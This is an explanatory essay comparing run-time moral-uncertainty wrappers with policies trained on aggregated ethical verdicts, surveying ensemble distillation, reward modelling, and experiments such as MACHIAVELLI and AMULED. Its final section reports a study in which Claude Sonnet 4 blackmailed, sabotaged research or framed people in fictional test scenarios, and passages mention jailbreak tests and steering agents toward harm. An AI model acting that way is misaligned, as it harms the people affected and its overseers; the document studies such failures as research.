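A developer can also train in the disagreement the wrong way, by sampling theories in proportion to their credences and training the policy to write the reply each sampled theory ranks highest. The policy then learns to reproduce the moral parliament's lottery, which every theory rated below a guaranteed C. The policy should instead learn to predict the disagreement as a separate output that doesn't set the odds of each reply.

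### Ensemble distillation as a parallel

The closest technical parallel comes from image classification. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, and their averaged predictions are usually better than those of any one network. Because running many networks takes a lot of computation, developers often train a single "student" network to reproduce the average. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, point out that this discards the diversity of the predictions.

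Suppose an ensemble's average prediction for each of two pictures is a 50 per cent chance of a cat. For a blurred picture, every network gives 50 per cent. For a picture unlike anything in the training data, half the networks give 100 per cent and half give zero. Malinin and colleagues measure the disagreement as

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the blurred picture and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the unfamiliar one. A student that learns only from averages gets the same target for both.

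Ensemble distribution distillation instead trains the student on every network's prediction. The student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution rather than a single set of class probabilities. This distribution describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are, so to fit the data, the student has to reproduce the spread of the networks' predictions as well as their average.

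The experiments used ensembles of 100 networks and two kinds of student model, one trained on the average of the networks' predictions and the other on their distribution. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, both students misclassified about 28 per cent of test images, compared with 26.3 per cent for the ensemble and 30.4 per cent for a single network. The students differed in how well they recognised that an image came from another dataset. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the student trained on averages scored 73.8, slightly below the single network's 75.6. The student trained on the distribution scored 83.8 and the ensemble 88.4.

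On an artificial dataset, a student trained this way showed little uncertainty in some regions far from its training data until the researchers added the ensemble's predictions for distant points. A Dirichlet distribution also fits badly when the ensemble's predictions form several clusters or a crescent, and moral theories that divide into camps could cause the same problem. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) avoids having to choose a shape for the distribution by giving the student a separate output for each network, on top of shared layers. This is the closest match to training on each theory's scores, since a developer could give each theory its own output. Choiceworthiness scores would need a version of these methods that predicts numbers instead of class labels. *Hydra* was also tested on tasks that require predicting numbers, and *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends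 the Dirichlet approach to them.

Disagreement among moral theories means something different from disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. The networks are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which of them dissents, but it matters a great deal whether the objection to a lie comes from deontology or care ethics. The networks also estimate the same correct label and tend to agree on familiar inputs, so their disagreement is a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Utilitarians and deontologists, however, disagree about trolley problems that both have studied for decades, and more examples wouldn't bring them to agree. The networks' outputs are also easier to combine because they are all probabilities, which a developer can average directly. Before averaging the theories' scores, a developer would have to ask whether they share a unit.

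### Training on votes installs Borda

Evaluators may find it easier to judge which of two replies is better under a theory than to score each one. A developer could pick a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, record which of two replies is better under it, and repeat this many times. Each theory's share of the training data would then roughly match its credence, so this seems a faithful way to train the aggregated verdict into the model.

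When the lie and the blunt truth are the only options, however, utilitarianism and care ethics both favour the lie, which gets 65 per cent of the votes. A policy trained on those votes learns to prefer the lie. MEC scores the blunt truth higher, by 5.25 to 5.00, so a policy trained on MEC verdicts learns to prefer the blunt truth.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show which aggregation rule a model learns from such votes. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies and then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards. The standard reward model gives each reply y a reward r(y) and predicts that people will choose y over another reply z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). It has no information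 about who made each choice or by what standard. They call such missing information hidden context, and they prove that the fitted rewards rank replies by Borda count, which here means a reply's average chance of beating the others.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the ideal case of unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any set of rewards. When training has minimised the loss, every reply y satisfies

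average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

The right side is y's Borda count. The left side increases with r(y), so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

| Reply | MEC total | Average share of votes against the other replies | Fitted reward, relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lie | 5.00 | 55% | 0.55 |
| B: blunt truth | 5.25 | 35% | 0 |
| C: truthful, gentle deferral | 7.75 | 60% | 0.69 |

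Both methods rank C, the gentle deferral, first, so a developer who checked only the top choice would see no difference. But the vote-trained model ranks the lie close behind C and would lie whenever C was unavailable.

Collecting more votes wouldn't help. If deontology gave the blunt truth 9 points instead of 10, every vote would stay the same, but B's MEC total would fall to 4.90 and the lie would score higher. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context cannot always identify the ranking by expected utility.

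Recording scores instead of votes fixes this. A sampled theory gives the lie 8 points in 45 per cent of rounds, 0 in 35 per cent and 7 in 20 per cent. A model fitted to these scores by least squares learns their average, 5.00. Least-squares training on sampled scores therefore reproduces MEC if the theories share a scale.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rules produce the same ranking if the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. This is a plausible model of tired or careless raters, but it doesn't suit moral theories, because deontology lowers the scores of lies in particular.

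Borda may still be a reasonable rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages each option's percentile across judges, which tends to reduce the influence of extreme scores. In their example, a college-admissions assistant learns from mostly well-off students, who slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer applicants. Borda leaves out the information, although it matters enormously to the minority who need it. The same insensitivity to strength of preference would protect a developer from fanaticism, but a developer who planned to use MEC risks installing Borda by accident.

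Other steps in preparing the data can change the rule again. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training. This results in the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Near-duplicate replies also affect vote shares. If the comparison data contained ten paraphrases of the blunt truth instead of one, C's lead over the lie in average vote share would shrink from 5 percentage points to less than 1, even though no theory's assessment of either reply had changed.

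Some of the lost disagreement can be recovered from the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a distribution of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. In their dataset, raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the models were trained without labels showing which standard applied. The average scores explained 53 per cent of the estimated variation on the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 per cent on the separate halves. The lower figure was a sign that the combined data left out something that affected the ratings.

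An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25 per cent of tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Distributional models, which estimate a distribution of scores for each reply, reduced this to 13 per cent in the better variant when replies were judged by the bottom 1 per cent of their distributions, with little loss in recognising helpful replies. Without this scoring rule, they did worse than the ordinary model (31 and 32 per cent). The tests used two rating standards and no ethical theories. Because the method estimates each reply's distribution separately, it could show that the lie and the blunt truth are both disputed, but not that the theories which favour one oppose the other.

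### Verdicts that depend on the menu

Sometimes even the verdict can't survive training, because it depends on which other options were available. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this with an agent that can let a runaway trolley hit X people or switch it to a track where it hits one. In another version the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. With X = 5, the scores are:

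| Theory | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose the agent uses variance voting and normalises within this single decision. Without the doomsday option, two options remain, and their scores end up two standard deviations apart under each theory. The theories rank these options in opposite orders, so the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.50.

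Adding the doomsday option raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores to 140 and that of the deontological scores to 4.5. Divided by these standard deviations, the utilitarian preference for switching is 4/140, or 0.029, and the deontological preference for doing nothing is 1/4.5, or 0.222. The agent switches only if its credence in utilitarianism, c, satisfies c × 0.029 > (1 − c) × 0.222, so c must be above about 0.89. Adding doomsday can therefore change whether the agent switches, even though both theories rank it last and the agent never chooses it.

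This calculation simplifies Ecoffet and Lehman's method, which normalises across states. But their trained agents changed in the same direction. Once doomsday was available, they often did nothing where they had previously switched.

Variance voting therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not make the agent switch from one existing option to another. Arrow's theorem shows that any deterministic voting system that satisfies this condition and always respects unanimous preferences must let a single voter dictate the result. MEC avoids this problem because it assumes that the theories' scores are already comparable. Ecoffet and Lehman also tested Nash voting, in which each theory has a limited budget of votes, used strategically. Adding the doomsday option didn't affect it, but in another trolley problem it almost never chose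 a compromise that was neither theory's favourite.

Distillation is difficult because a standard reward model scores each response alone. With a utilitarian credence of 0.70, the verdict is to switch when there are two options and to do nothing when there are three. A reward model that sees only the situation and one response must rank switching either above or below doing nothing, so it will get one of the two cases wrong. A policy that writes a single reply never receives a list of options. The developer could supply the full list as an input, or normalise against a fixed reference set. Deleting options that every theory ranks below another would solve the doomsday case, but Ecoffet and Lehman say it isn't obvious how to extend this to more complex cases.

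Training on these verdicts doesn't remove the effect of a monstrous option that nobody will choose, so the loss doesn't help someone who thinks such an option shouldn't affect the decision. If most of the training menus contained a monstrous option, perhaps to teach the policy to refuse it, a policy trained with 0.70 credence in utilitarianism would learn to do nothing even when the only alternative was to switch.

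### How confident models are in moral dilemmas

Training on bare verdicts might do little harm if a language model already had some sense of which dilemmas people dispute. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 680 dilemmas with no clearly better action, asking about each one repeatedly in six different forms. Most of the models were uncertain, but several commercial models, including GPT-4, favoured one action by about 80 to 20 on average. The paper suggests that training on human preferences had given these models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases. That remains a hypothesis, since the confident models also tended to be the largest in their families.

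Later models give more decided answers. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 of the same dilemmas. For 19 of them, the median probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule was below 50 per cent, and newer models from most providers kept to the rules more firmly than older ones. Sauter and Schirmer also compared models with a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, sorting the human answers into rule-breaking, ambiguous and rule-keeping. GPT-4o-mini matched the human category 65 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it half the time.

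When the researchers added details about consequences, suffering or a family tie, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that had strongly favoured the rule shifted about as much as the undecided ones, so a model's confidence was a poor predictor of how much a new detail would shift its answer.

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) asked 32 open models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, to see whether the models' confidence depends on the dilemma. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are much less sure whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both questions, and their confidence varied more from model to model than from one moral dimension to another. A distilled policy's confidence could therefore reflect the base model more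 than how disputed the case is.

Kwon and colleagues then switched off random parts of the models' attention mechanism while the models were answering. With a 10 per cent dropout rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to average human preferences. The average uncertainty on individual dilemmas hardly changed, although the researchers present the result as a benefit of lower confidence. Instead, the answers varied more from one dilemma to another. So the experiment doesn't show that dropout helps a model recognise which dilemmas are disputed.

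Models also rarely express indecision, even when given the option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied the allocation of donor organs and included an option to flip a coin. People often declined to make a definite choice when the considerations were closely balanced, but the models seldom did. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the spread of human judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas and found a match only where people largely agreed. Conditioning the models on samples of the values that people had cited improved the match by 64 per cent. This didn't require retraining, so it is closer to a run-time method than to distillation.

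Training can preserve some of the disagreement if the data contain it. *Scruples* (2020) trained models to predict how people's verdicts on real-life anecdotes were divided. Measured by cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted shares fit better, uniform guessing scored 1.61, the best model 1.03 and the best achievable result 0.74, so the model closed about two-thirds of the gap. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned three much larger language models on the *Scruples* data, which brought them closer to the human distributions, though not as close as the older models had come. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) found that training on the spread of annotators' labels for moral values also made a model's confidence follow human disagreement more closely.

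All these data record how people's judgments were split, but not which ethical theory lay behind each one. A policy trained the same way could learn that the verdict on the lie is split 65–35 without learning that the 35 per cent comes from deontology.

### Whether a policy needs the spread

One reply is that the carer wants a good answer, and the policy can give one without knowing how the theories divided. This is largely right under MEC, because once the credences and the scale are fixed, the averages determine the choice, and a wrapper ignores the spread at that point too. The image experiments also support this reply. On CIFAR-10, an easier set of photographs, the student trained on averages made slightly fewer errors than the one trained on the distribution (6.7 per cent against 7.3). Malinin and colleagues found that training on the distribution did slightly worse on their artificial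 data too, and suggest that learning the spread takes up some of a network's capacity.

A developer can also train the policy to take many of the actions that the spread would be used to choose. If the policy should refer close cases to a person, the training data can give "refer" as the correct response whenever the margin is below 1. If it should acknowledge a serious objection, the target reply can include the acknowledgement. The policy then behaves as it would if it had access to the margin, at least in cases like those in its training data. Changing the threshold from 1 to 2 would mean relabelling the cases and training again.

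The developer can also keep the nine scores for each training case in a file and use them to look up why the carer's verdict was C. But the file has no scores for a case that wasn't in training, such as the parent with dementia who asks about the pet again every morning. If the policy answers the parent with a lie, the developer would have to run the evaluator on that reply to find out which theories it conflicts with and how strongly.

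## What have experiments with each design found?

A fair comparison would give a wrapper and a distilled policy the same theories, credences and aggregation rule, and run both on the same cases. Each experiment described here covers part of that. Two work on combining several theories' judgments at run time but have no policy to wrap. Another trains a policy on combined judgments but has no wrapper to compare it with. The closest to a direct comparison uses harm classifiers instead of ethical theories.

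### Combining theories at run time

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built the scoring and combining steps of a wrapper. They fine-tuned three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a fairly small language model, each on a different part of ETHICS, a dataset of crowdworkers' judgments about short descriptions of behaviour. The utilitarian model scores how well things go for the person described. The deontological model outputs the probability that an action is permissible. The virtue model picks the word that best fits the action from a list of 695 character traits, then scores the action by how positive or negative that word is.

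All three theories have equal credence, which roughly matches their support among philosophers in a 2020 survey. Takeshita and colleagues call their rule MEC, but they divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation before adding them, which is how variance voting is calculated.

Takeshita and colleagues tested the models on another part of ETHICS, which records commonsense judgments about whether an action is wrong. The utilitarian model was right 76.5 per cent of the time, the deontological model 71.5 per cent, the virtue model 77.1 per cent and the combination 82.3 per cent. Much of the combination's improvement could come from averaging out errors. If three classifiers with those accuracies made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among them would be right about 84 per cent of the time, whatever they were classifying. Agreement with common sense is also an awkward measure of success,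 because Takeshita and colleagues turned to ethical theories partly in case common sense is mistaken.

Takeshita and colleagues also compared the combination with Delphi, an earlier model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. Three doctoral students in philosophy looked at 20 pairs of actions and found that four pairs gave too little context to judge. On the other 16, the combination's output matched their moral judgments 14 times and Delphi's 13 times. All three students thought that neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two of them thought that neither would help a layperson, because neither gives reasons. The researchers had expected the separate scores of the three theories to serve as a kind of explanation.

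The pairs are also a weak test of how credences affect verdicts. Takeshita and colleagues normalise each theory's scores over the options under comparison, since a representative set of actions is hard to choose. With only two options, this makes the gap between them the same under every theory, so the verdict goes to whichever option two of the three theories prefer. The carer's credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 would have produced the same verdicts as equal ones, because any two of them sum to more than half. The test cases included no moral dilemmas, where the theories would be most likely to disagree. The utilitarian training data concern only the person in the sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected.

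This system only ranks the options it receives. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a system, inspired by the moral parliament, that also writes them. Each delegate represents one theory and consists of three models: a generator that writes an answer, a modifier that rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1. With three delegates, each answer passes through the other two delegates' modifiers before all three evaluators score it. The system then chooses the answer with the highest credence-weighted total, which is MEC on a common scale. One question would take 18 model calls: three to write answers, six to rewrite them and nine to score the results.

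Ouwerx and colleagues give the example of twenty people on a desert island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares that match each person's stated calorie needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that people must not lie about their needs. None of the three had started with that answer. Reinforcement learning would train each modifier, with one reward for a high score from its own evaluator and another for a high score from the parliament as a whole. The researchers saw that a deontological modifier might then recommend sacrificing one person to save five because the other evaluators would score that answer highly. They therefore give the bonus for winning a round only if the modifier's own evaluator also scores the answer highly enough.

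All of this remained a proposal except the evaluators, which Ouwerx and colleagues tested using Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. They showed the chatbots 40 question-and-answer pairs, each with scores chosen by humans under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The chatbots then scored 20 new items. Their squared errors totalled 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. When the chatbots saw no examples and gave one score for all three theories, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6 respectively. On average, the examples and separate scores reduced the error by 57.3 per cent.

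That baseline could hardly have done well, because a single score cannot match three different targets. In one test item, the answer is that lying is wrong even if it hurts nobody, and the target scores are 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best possible single score is 0.63, which has a squared error of 0.45 on this item. The test also cannot separate the benefit of the examples from the benefit of giving three scores, because it changes both at once.

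The size of the remaining errors is more useful to a developer. The totals correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.22 to 0.25 per score, or more than two points on the carer's ten-point scale. An error that large in the utilitarian score alone would shift a reply's MEC total by about one point, four times the gap between the totals for the blunt truth and the lie. The chatbots tested were from 2023, and newer ones may well score more accurately.

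### Training a policy on fused judgments

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) presents AMULED, a system that uses the distillation design. It starts with an agent that has learned a task by reinforcement learning, with no ethical reward. GPT-4o-mini then receives a text description of each situation and, from each of five perspectives (consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice), divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions. A fusion procedure combines the five sets of beliefs, and the agent's reward is the combined belief in the action it chose.

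In this second stage, a KL penalty for departing from the first agent's behaviour replaces the agent's original task reward. The objective at each step therefore has the same form as J, with the fused belief in place of V.

The fusion procedure comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It first measures how much each pair of perspectives disagrees, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the entropy-based measure that Malinin and colleagues apply to ensembles, here with two members. Each perspective's credibility is 1 divided by its average divergence from the others, rescaled so that the credibilities sum to 1. The procedure then multiplies each credibility by e^H, where H is the entropy of that perspective's beliefs, and rescales again, so an undecided perspective gains weight relative to a decided one. Finally, it uses these weights to average the perspectives'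 beliefs in each action, giving w(a).

The last step uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence, to combine this average with itself four times. Dempster's rule is complicated when evidence supports a group of actions without distinguishing among them. Here each belief concerns a single action, so the rule just multiplies the beliefs and rescales them. With five perspectives, the result is

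fused(a) = w(a)⁵ / Σ w(b)⁵

where the sum runs over all the available actions b.

Suppose a robot can go up, or go right and wake a sleeping baby. Four perspectives assign a belief of 0.6 to going right, and deontology assigns only 0.1. A plain average gives a tie, with 0.5 for each move. In the fusion, each of the four agreeing perspectives gets a credibility of 4/17, and deontology gets 1/17. Because deontology's beliefs are also the most one-sided, its final weight falls to about 4 per cent. The weighted average belief in going right is then 0.58. Raising the beliefs in both moves to the fifth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 increases this to 0.83, which gives the robot a strong reward for waking the baby.

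Giving less weight to a source that disagrees with the others makes sense for sensors, since a thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken. But a moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be right, and a developer might have given it a high credence for good reasons. Two nearly identical theories would also receive more weight than two distinct ones, because each would lower the other's average divergence. Dubey and colleagues include a place for credences in the prompt to GPT-4o-mini, but each perspective in the main system has a credence of 1 in itself and 0 in the rest. The fusion weights depend on the pattern of agreement in each situation, so AMULED trains on moral judgments aggregated without a developer's credences.

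*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 450 cases as a mixture of consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, with weights that sum to 1, and reports a classification accuracy of 88.89 per cent. The weights estimate which theories best explain a case, so a weight of 0.6 on deontology doesn't mean that anyone is 60 per cent confident in deontology. The classifier is neither a wrapper nor a distilled policy.

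Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED in two small simulated worlds. In one, Finding Milk, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to reach milk. It should pass through the squares of five crying babies, which soothes them, and avoid those of six sleeping babies. The fine-tuned robot learned these ethical sub-goals almost perfectly and did better than one trained on simulated human feedback, which came from programmed policies that followed ethical rules. A robot trained on a hand-written reward of +1 for soothing a baby and −1 for waking one did better than both.

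The robot did not always find an ideal path to the milk, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to the language model. GPT-4o-mini sometimes recommended going right because the milk was in that direction, even after writing that a baby was asleep on that side and that waking it would be wrong. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. The reward might also contribute. Fused beliefs are never negative, so if the episode ends when the robot reaches the milk, a longer path collects more of them, and only the KL penalty discourages the detour.

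In the other world, a car drives on a five-lane road where it should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. The agent trained with a hand-written reward rescued the most grandmothers but had many collisions and lane changes. AMULED rescued fewer than that agent but more than the one trained on programmed feedback, and kept more of its original driving skill. It still had more collisions than the agent with no ethical training.

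Dubey and colleagues also tried replacing the fusion rule with a majority vote, the highest belief under any perspective, or a plain average. In 50 test episodes per rule, the fusion rule generally achieved the sub-goals best, except for lane changes. The researchers chose those sub-goals, so the result is weak evidence of which rule represents the five perspectives fairly. The perspectives themselves are also open to question. In the driving task, the consequentialist version stayed in its lane and rescued fewer grandmothers than the others, which is odd for a theory that judges actions by their results.

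These comparisons include only trained agents. They leave out the matching run-time wrapper, which would have consulted the fused beliefs at each step and used them to adjust the original agent's choices. That would have been a clean test, since the robot has only four possible moves and the wrapper could consider them all.

### The two designs on the same games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares run-time and training-time methods. The comparison uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which a player reads a scene and picks one of several actions. Annotations record the points each action earns and whether it involves deception, killing, stealing or other harm. Unethical actions often earn points, so an agent that learns only to score well tends to choose them.

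From the benchmark's 30 test games, Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten that cover many kinds of harm, and trained a separate agent for each game. An agent learns a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the points that will follow from it. The run-time method turns these values into probabilities and mixes them with a second set of probabilities from harm classifiers:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_attribute(a)

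P_RL comes from the game agent, and P_attribute favours actions that the classifiers rate as harmless. The classifiers have no influence at α = 0, and the choice of action depends only on them at α = 1.

Pan and colleagues introduced the training-time method with the benchmark in 2023. It adds an "artificial conscience", a classifier that predicts immorality, harm to others' wellbeing and power-seeking. If the classifier's score for an action passes a threshold, the method subtracts a penalty from the action's Q-value.

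| Agent | Game points (% of maximum) | Total violations (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Run-time shaping, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 |
| Run-time shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Run-time shaping, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Perfect harm labels | 13.1 | 82.3 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their run-time method behaves more ethically than the agent with the conscience. At α = 0.5, the totals support this by a small margin, but the run-time method earns far fewer points. The agent with the conscience commits 35 per cent fewer violations than the reward-only agent and keeps 93 per cent of its points. The agent shaped at run time commits 38 per cent fewer violations and keeps 53 per cent of the points. It commits as many violations as an agent that picks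 actions at random, and earns only a few more points.

Which agent is better depends on w, the number of game points a developer would give up to avoid one unit on the violations scale. If each agent is scored by its points minus w times its violations, the conscience agent beats the reward-only agent once w exceeds about 0.04. From there until w reaches about 1.4, it scores highest among the agents in the table that a developer could actually build. Above 1.4, shaping at α = 1.0 scores highest. Shaping at α = 0.5 never does, but it could still be the best choice if the developer capped violations instead of weighting them. With a cap of 101, for example, it earns the most points of the agents that qualify. The benchmark doesn't establish whether a weight or a cap is appropriate, or how large either should be.

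The totals also put the run-time method at a disadvantage because they average over separate shaped agents, each steered away from only one kind of harm. For all ten kinds of ethical violation, the agent shaped at α = 0.5 to avoid that kind committed fewer violations of it than the conscience agent did. The shaped agents scored 78.9 for deception and 75.3 for intending harm, against 98.4 and 113.8 for the conscience agent. A developer who cared mainly about deception would find the run-time method much more attractive than the totals suggest. But these ten results come from ten separately shaped agents. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered one agent away from two harms at once, with equal weights, total violations fell overall, though results for individual harms varied widely.

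Much of the lost reward may come from the mixing formula rather than from acting at run time. Suppose three actions all look harmless and the game agent gives the best one a probability of 0.90. The classifiers rate the three equally, so they give each about 0.33. At α = 0.5, mixing lowers the best action's probability to about 0.62. The conscience would not change the agent's probabilities in this case, because it subtracts a penalty only when it detects harm.

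The figures fit this explanation. The reward-only agent loses about ten points when shaping is added at α = 0.2, and only seven more when α rises to 1.0. The conscience agent also loses about nine points when Mujtaba and colleagues add shaping at α = 0.2, while its violations fall by less than two. At α = 1.0, the shaped agent scores almost exactly the same as an agent choosing at random. A wrapper that subtracted penalties from Q-values might keep far more of the reward.

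It is also unclear whether the conscience agent is purely trained. Mujtaba and colleagues call it a training-time method and write that the conscience alters Q-values "during training", but they do not say whether they switched it off when they measured the agent's behaviour. The penalty changes which action the agent picks, so if the learned Q-values themselves still estimate only game points, switching the conscience off would have removed much of the agent's reason to avoid harm. If the conscience was still running, the 27.65 points and 105.70 violations are results for a hybrid of the two designs.

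The two methods also use different classifiers. The run-time classifiers identify 94 per cent of killings, but their reported scores imply that only about one in nine of their warnings of killing is right. Mujtaba and colleagues accept false alarms in order to miss few real harms. Their significance tests compare the shaped agents with the reward-only agent, so they do not test the gap of 5.6 between shaping and the conscience. For the shaped agents at α = 0.5, total violations had a standard deviation of 4.0 across the targets.

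None of these weights are credences over ethical theories. The run-time method gives equal weight to whichever harms it targets, and the total counts a white lie the same as a killing. Yet the games often force a choice between the two. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, which Mujtaba and colleagues attribute to scenes where the alternative to a serious wrong is a milder one. A moral aggregation rule is meant to determine how many lies are worth one life, but here the violation count sets that ratio at one to one by default.

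The run-time method has a practical advantage in that its classifiers, which were trained on other games, worked on the ten test games without retraining the agents, whereas the conscience method required a new agent for every game. The run-time method can also steer an agent towards harm and partly reverse the effects of conscience training.

### Prompting and training in language models

These game agents choose from short lists of actions, so their results may not carry over to a language model that writes its own replies. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on the games. They told it to be altruistic, follow moral rules and avoid seeking power, and it scored 12.39 points with violations at 96.98, close to the shaped agent's results at α = 0.8 (13.0 and 96.4). Llama 2 had no training on the games, so its low score reflects both restraint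 and a lack of skill.

*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) separates what prompting can do at run time from what training adds. It gives three small language models a list of 37 considerations from philosophy and psychology, including ethical theories and ways of handling moral uncertainty. Each model first selects the considerations that suit a dilemma, then reasons from them to an answer of yes, no or ambiguous, in English or one of five other languages.

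Prompting alone did not work reliably. In one example, the model had to decide whether someone who valued both public ethics and forgiveness would accept punishing a fire chief who took wood from felled trees. The model selected ten considerations but mentioned only two in its reasoning, and it approved the punishment when the correct answer was "ambiguous". A wrapper that asked one model to weigh several theories in a single pass could also leave some of them out. Scoring each theory separately, as Takeshita and colleagues do, avoids this.

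Lee and colleagues then trained each model on its own successful reasoning. They generated dilemmas in which a character's stated priorities determine the right answer, had the model reason about them, kept only the reasoning that reached that answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. Scores on three test sets, averaged, changed as follows:

| Model | No added method | Prompting | Prompting and training |
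|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.28 | 56.09 | 59.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.22 | 54.76 | 58.24 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.08 | 50.62 | 54.71 |

The score is macro-F1, which weights each type of answer equally regardless of frequency. Training improved every model's score, though Gemma's barely rose. The trained models still received the two-step prompts, so the last column measures the designs combined and doesn't show how a distilled policy would perform alone. *MET* also uses no credences. A developer could adapt its training method by keeping only the reasoning that ends in the aggregation rule's verdict, which would give the policy examples of how to reach the verdict as well as the verdict itself.

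*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. It obtained moral labels for the ETHICS cases from a model, without human annotation, by looking for answers that fit together. These labels were more accurate than those from ordinary prompting, and fine-tuning on them brought a further, modest gain. The study tested utilitarianism, deontology, justice and common sense separately and did not combine them.

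In *MET*, training helped more with some kinds of cases than others. On one test set that includes ambiguous dilemmas, Gemma's score fell from 40.03 to 34.97 after prompting and training, because the model had become more likely to answer with a plain yes or no. A third of its training examples had "ambiguous" as the correct answer.

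## Can a distilled policy depart from the intended credences?

A wrapper applies the carer's credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 until somebody edits them. A distilled policy has only the tendencies it learned in training, which can differ from what the intended credences recommend even if the policy reproduced every verdict in its training data. If the gap grows over time, the policy is drifting.

The evidence on how this happens comes from related research on moral advice, harmful behaviour, political opinions, personas and favourite animals. These studies show that language models can depart from what their developers intended. None of them trained a policy on credence-weighted verdicts, so they don't show how far such a policy would do so.

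### Learning the wrong pattern

Suppose the winning reply in most training cases, like the gentle deferral, puts off the details of bad news until the parent is ready. The policy could learn to weigh honesty against distress, as the developer intended, or it could learn the simpler habit of postponing bad news, which fits the same verdicts. The difference would appear when a parent has to decide by tomorrow whether to have an operation and asks what the scan showed. Postponement would probably score badly under all three theories, so the aggregation rule would reject it whatever the credences, but the policy might still postpone.

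Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it tried to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new replies with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in every transcript, but it was more likely to reason openly about its values. Training on these replies reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

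The most efficient training data looked quite unlike the test and consisted of transcripts in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the imitation scenarios. Much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to agree better with Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

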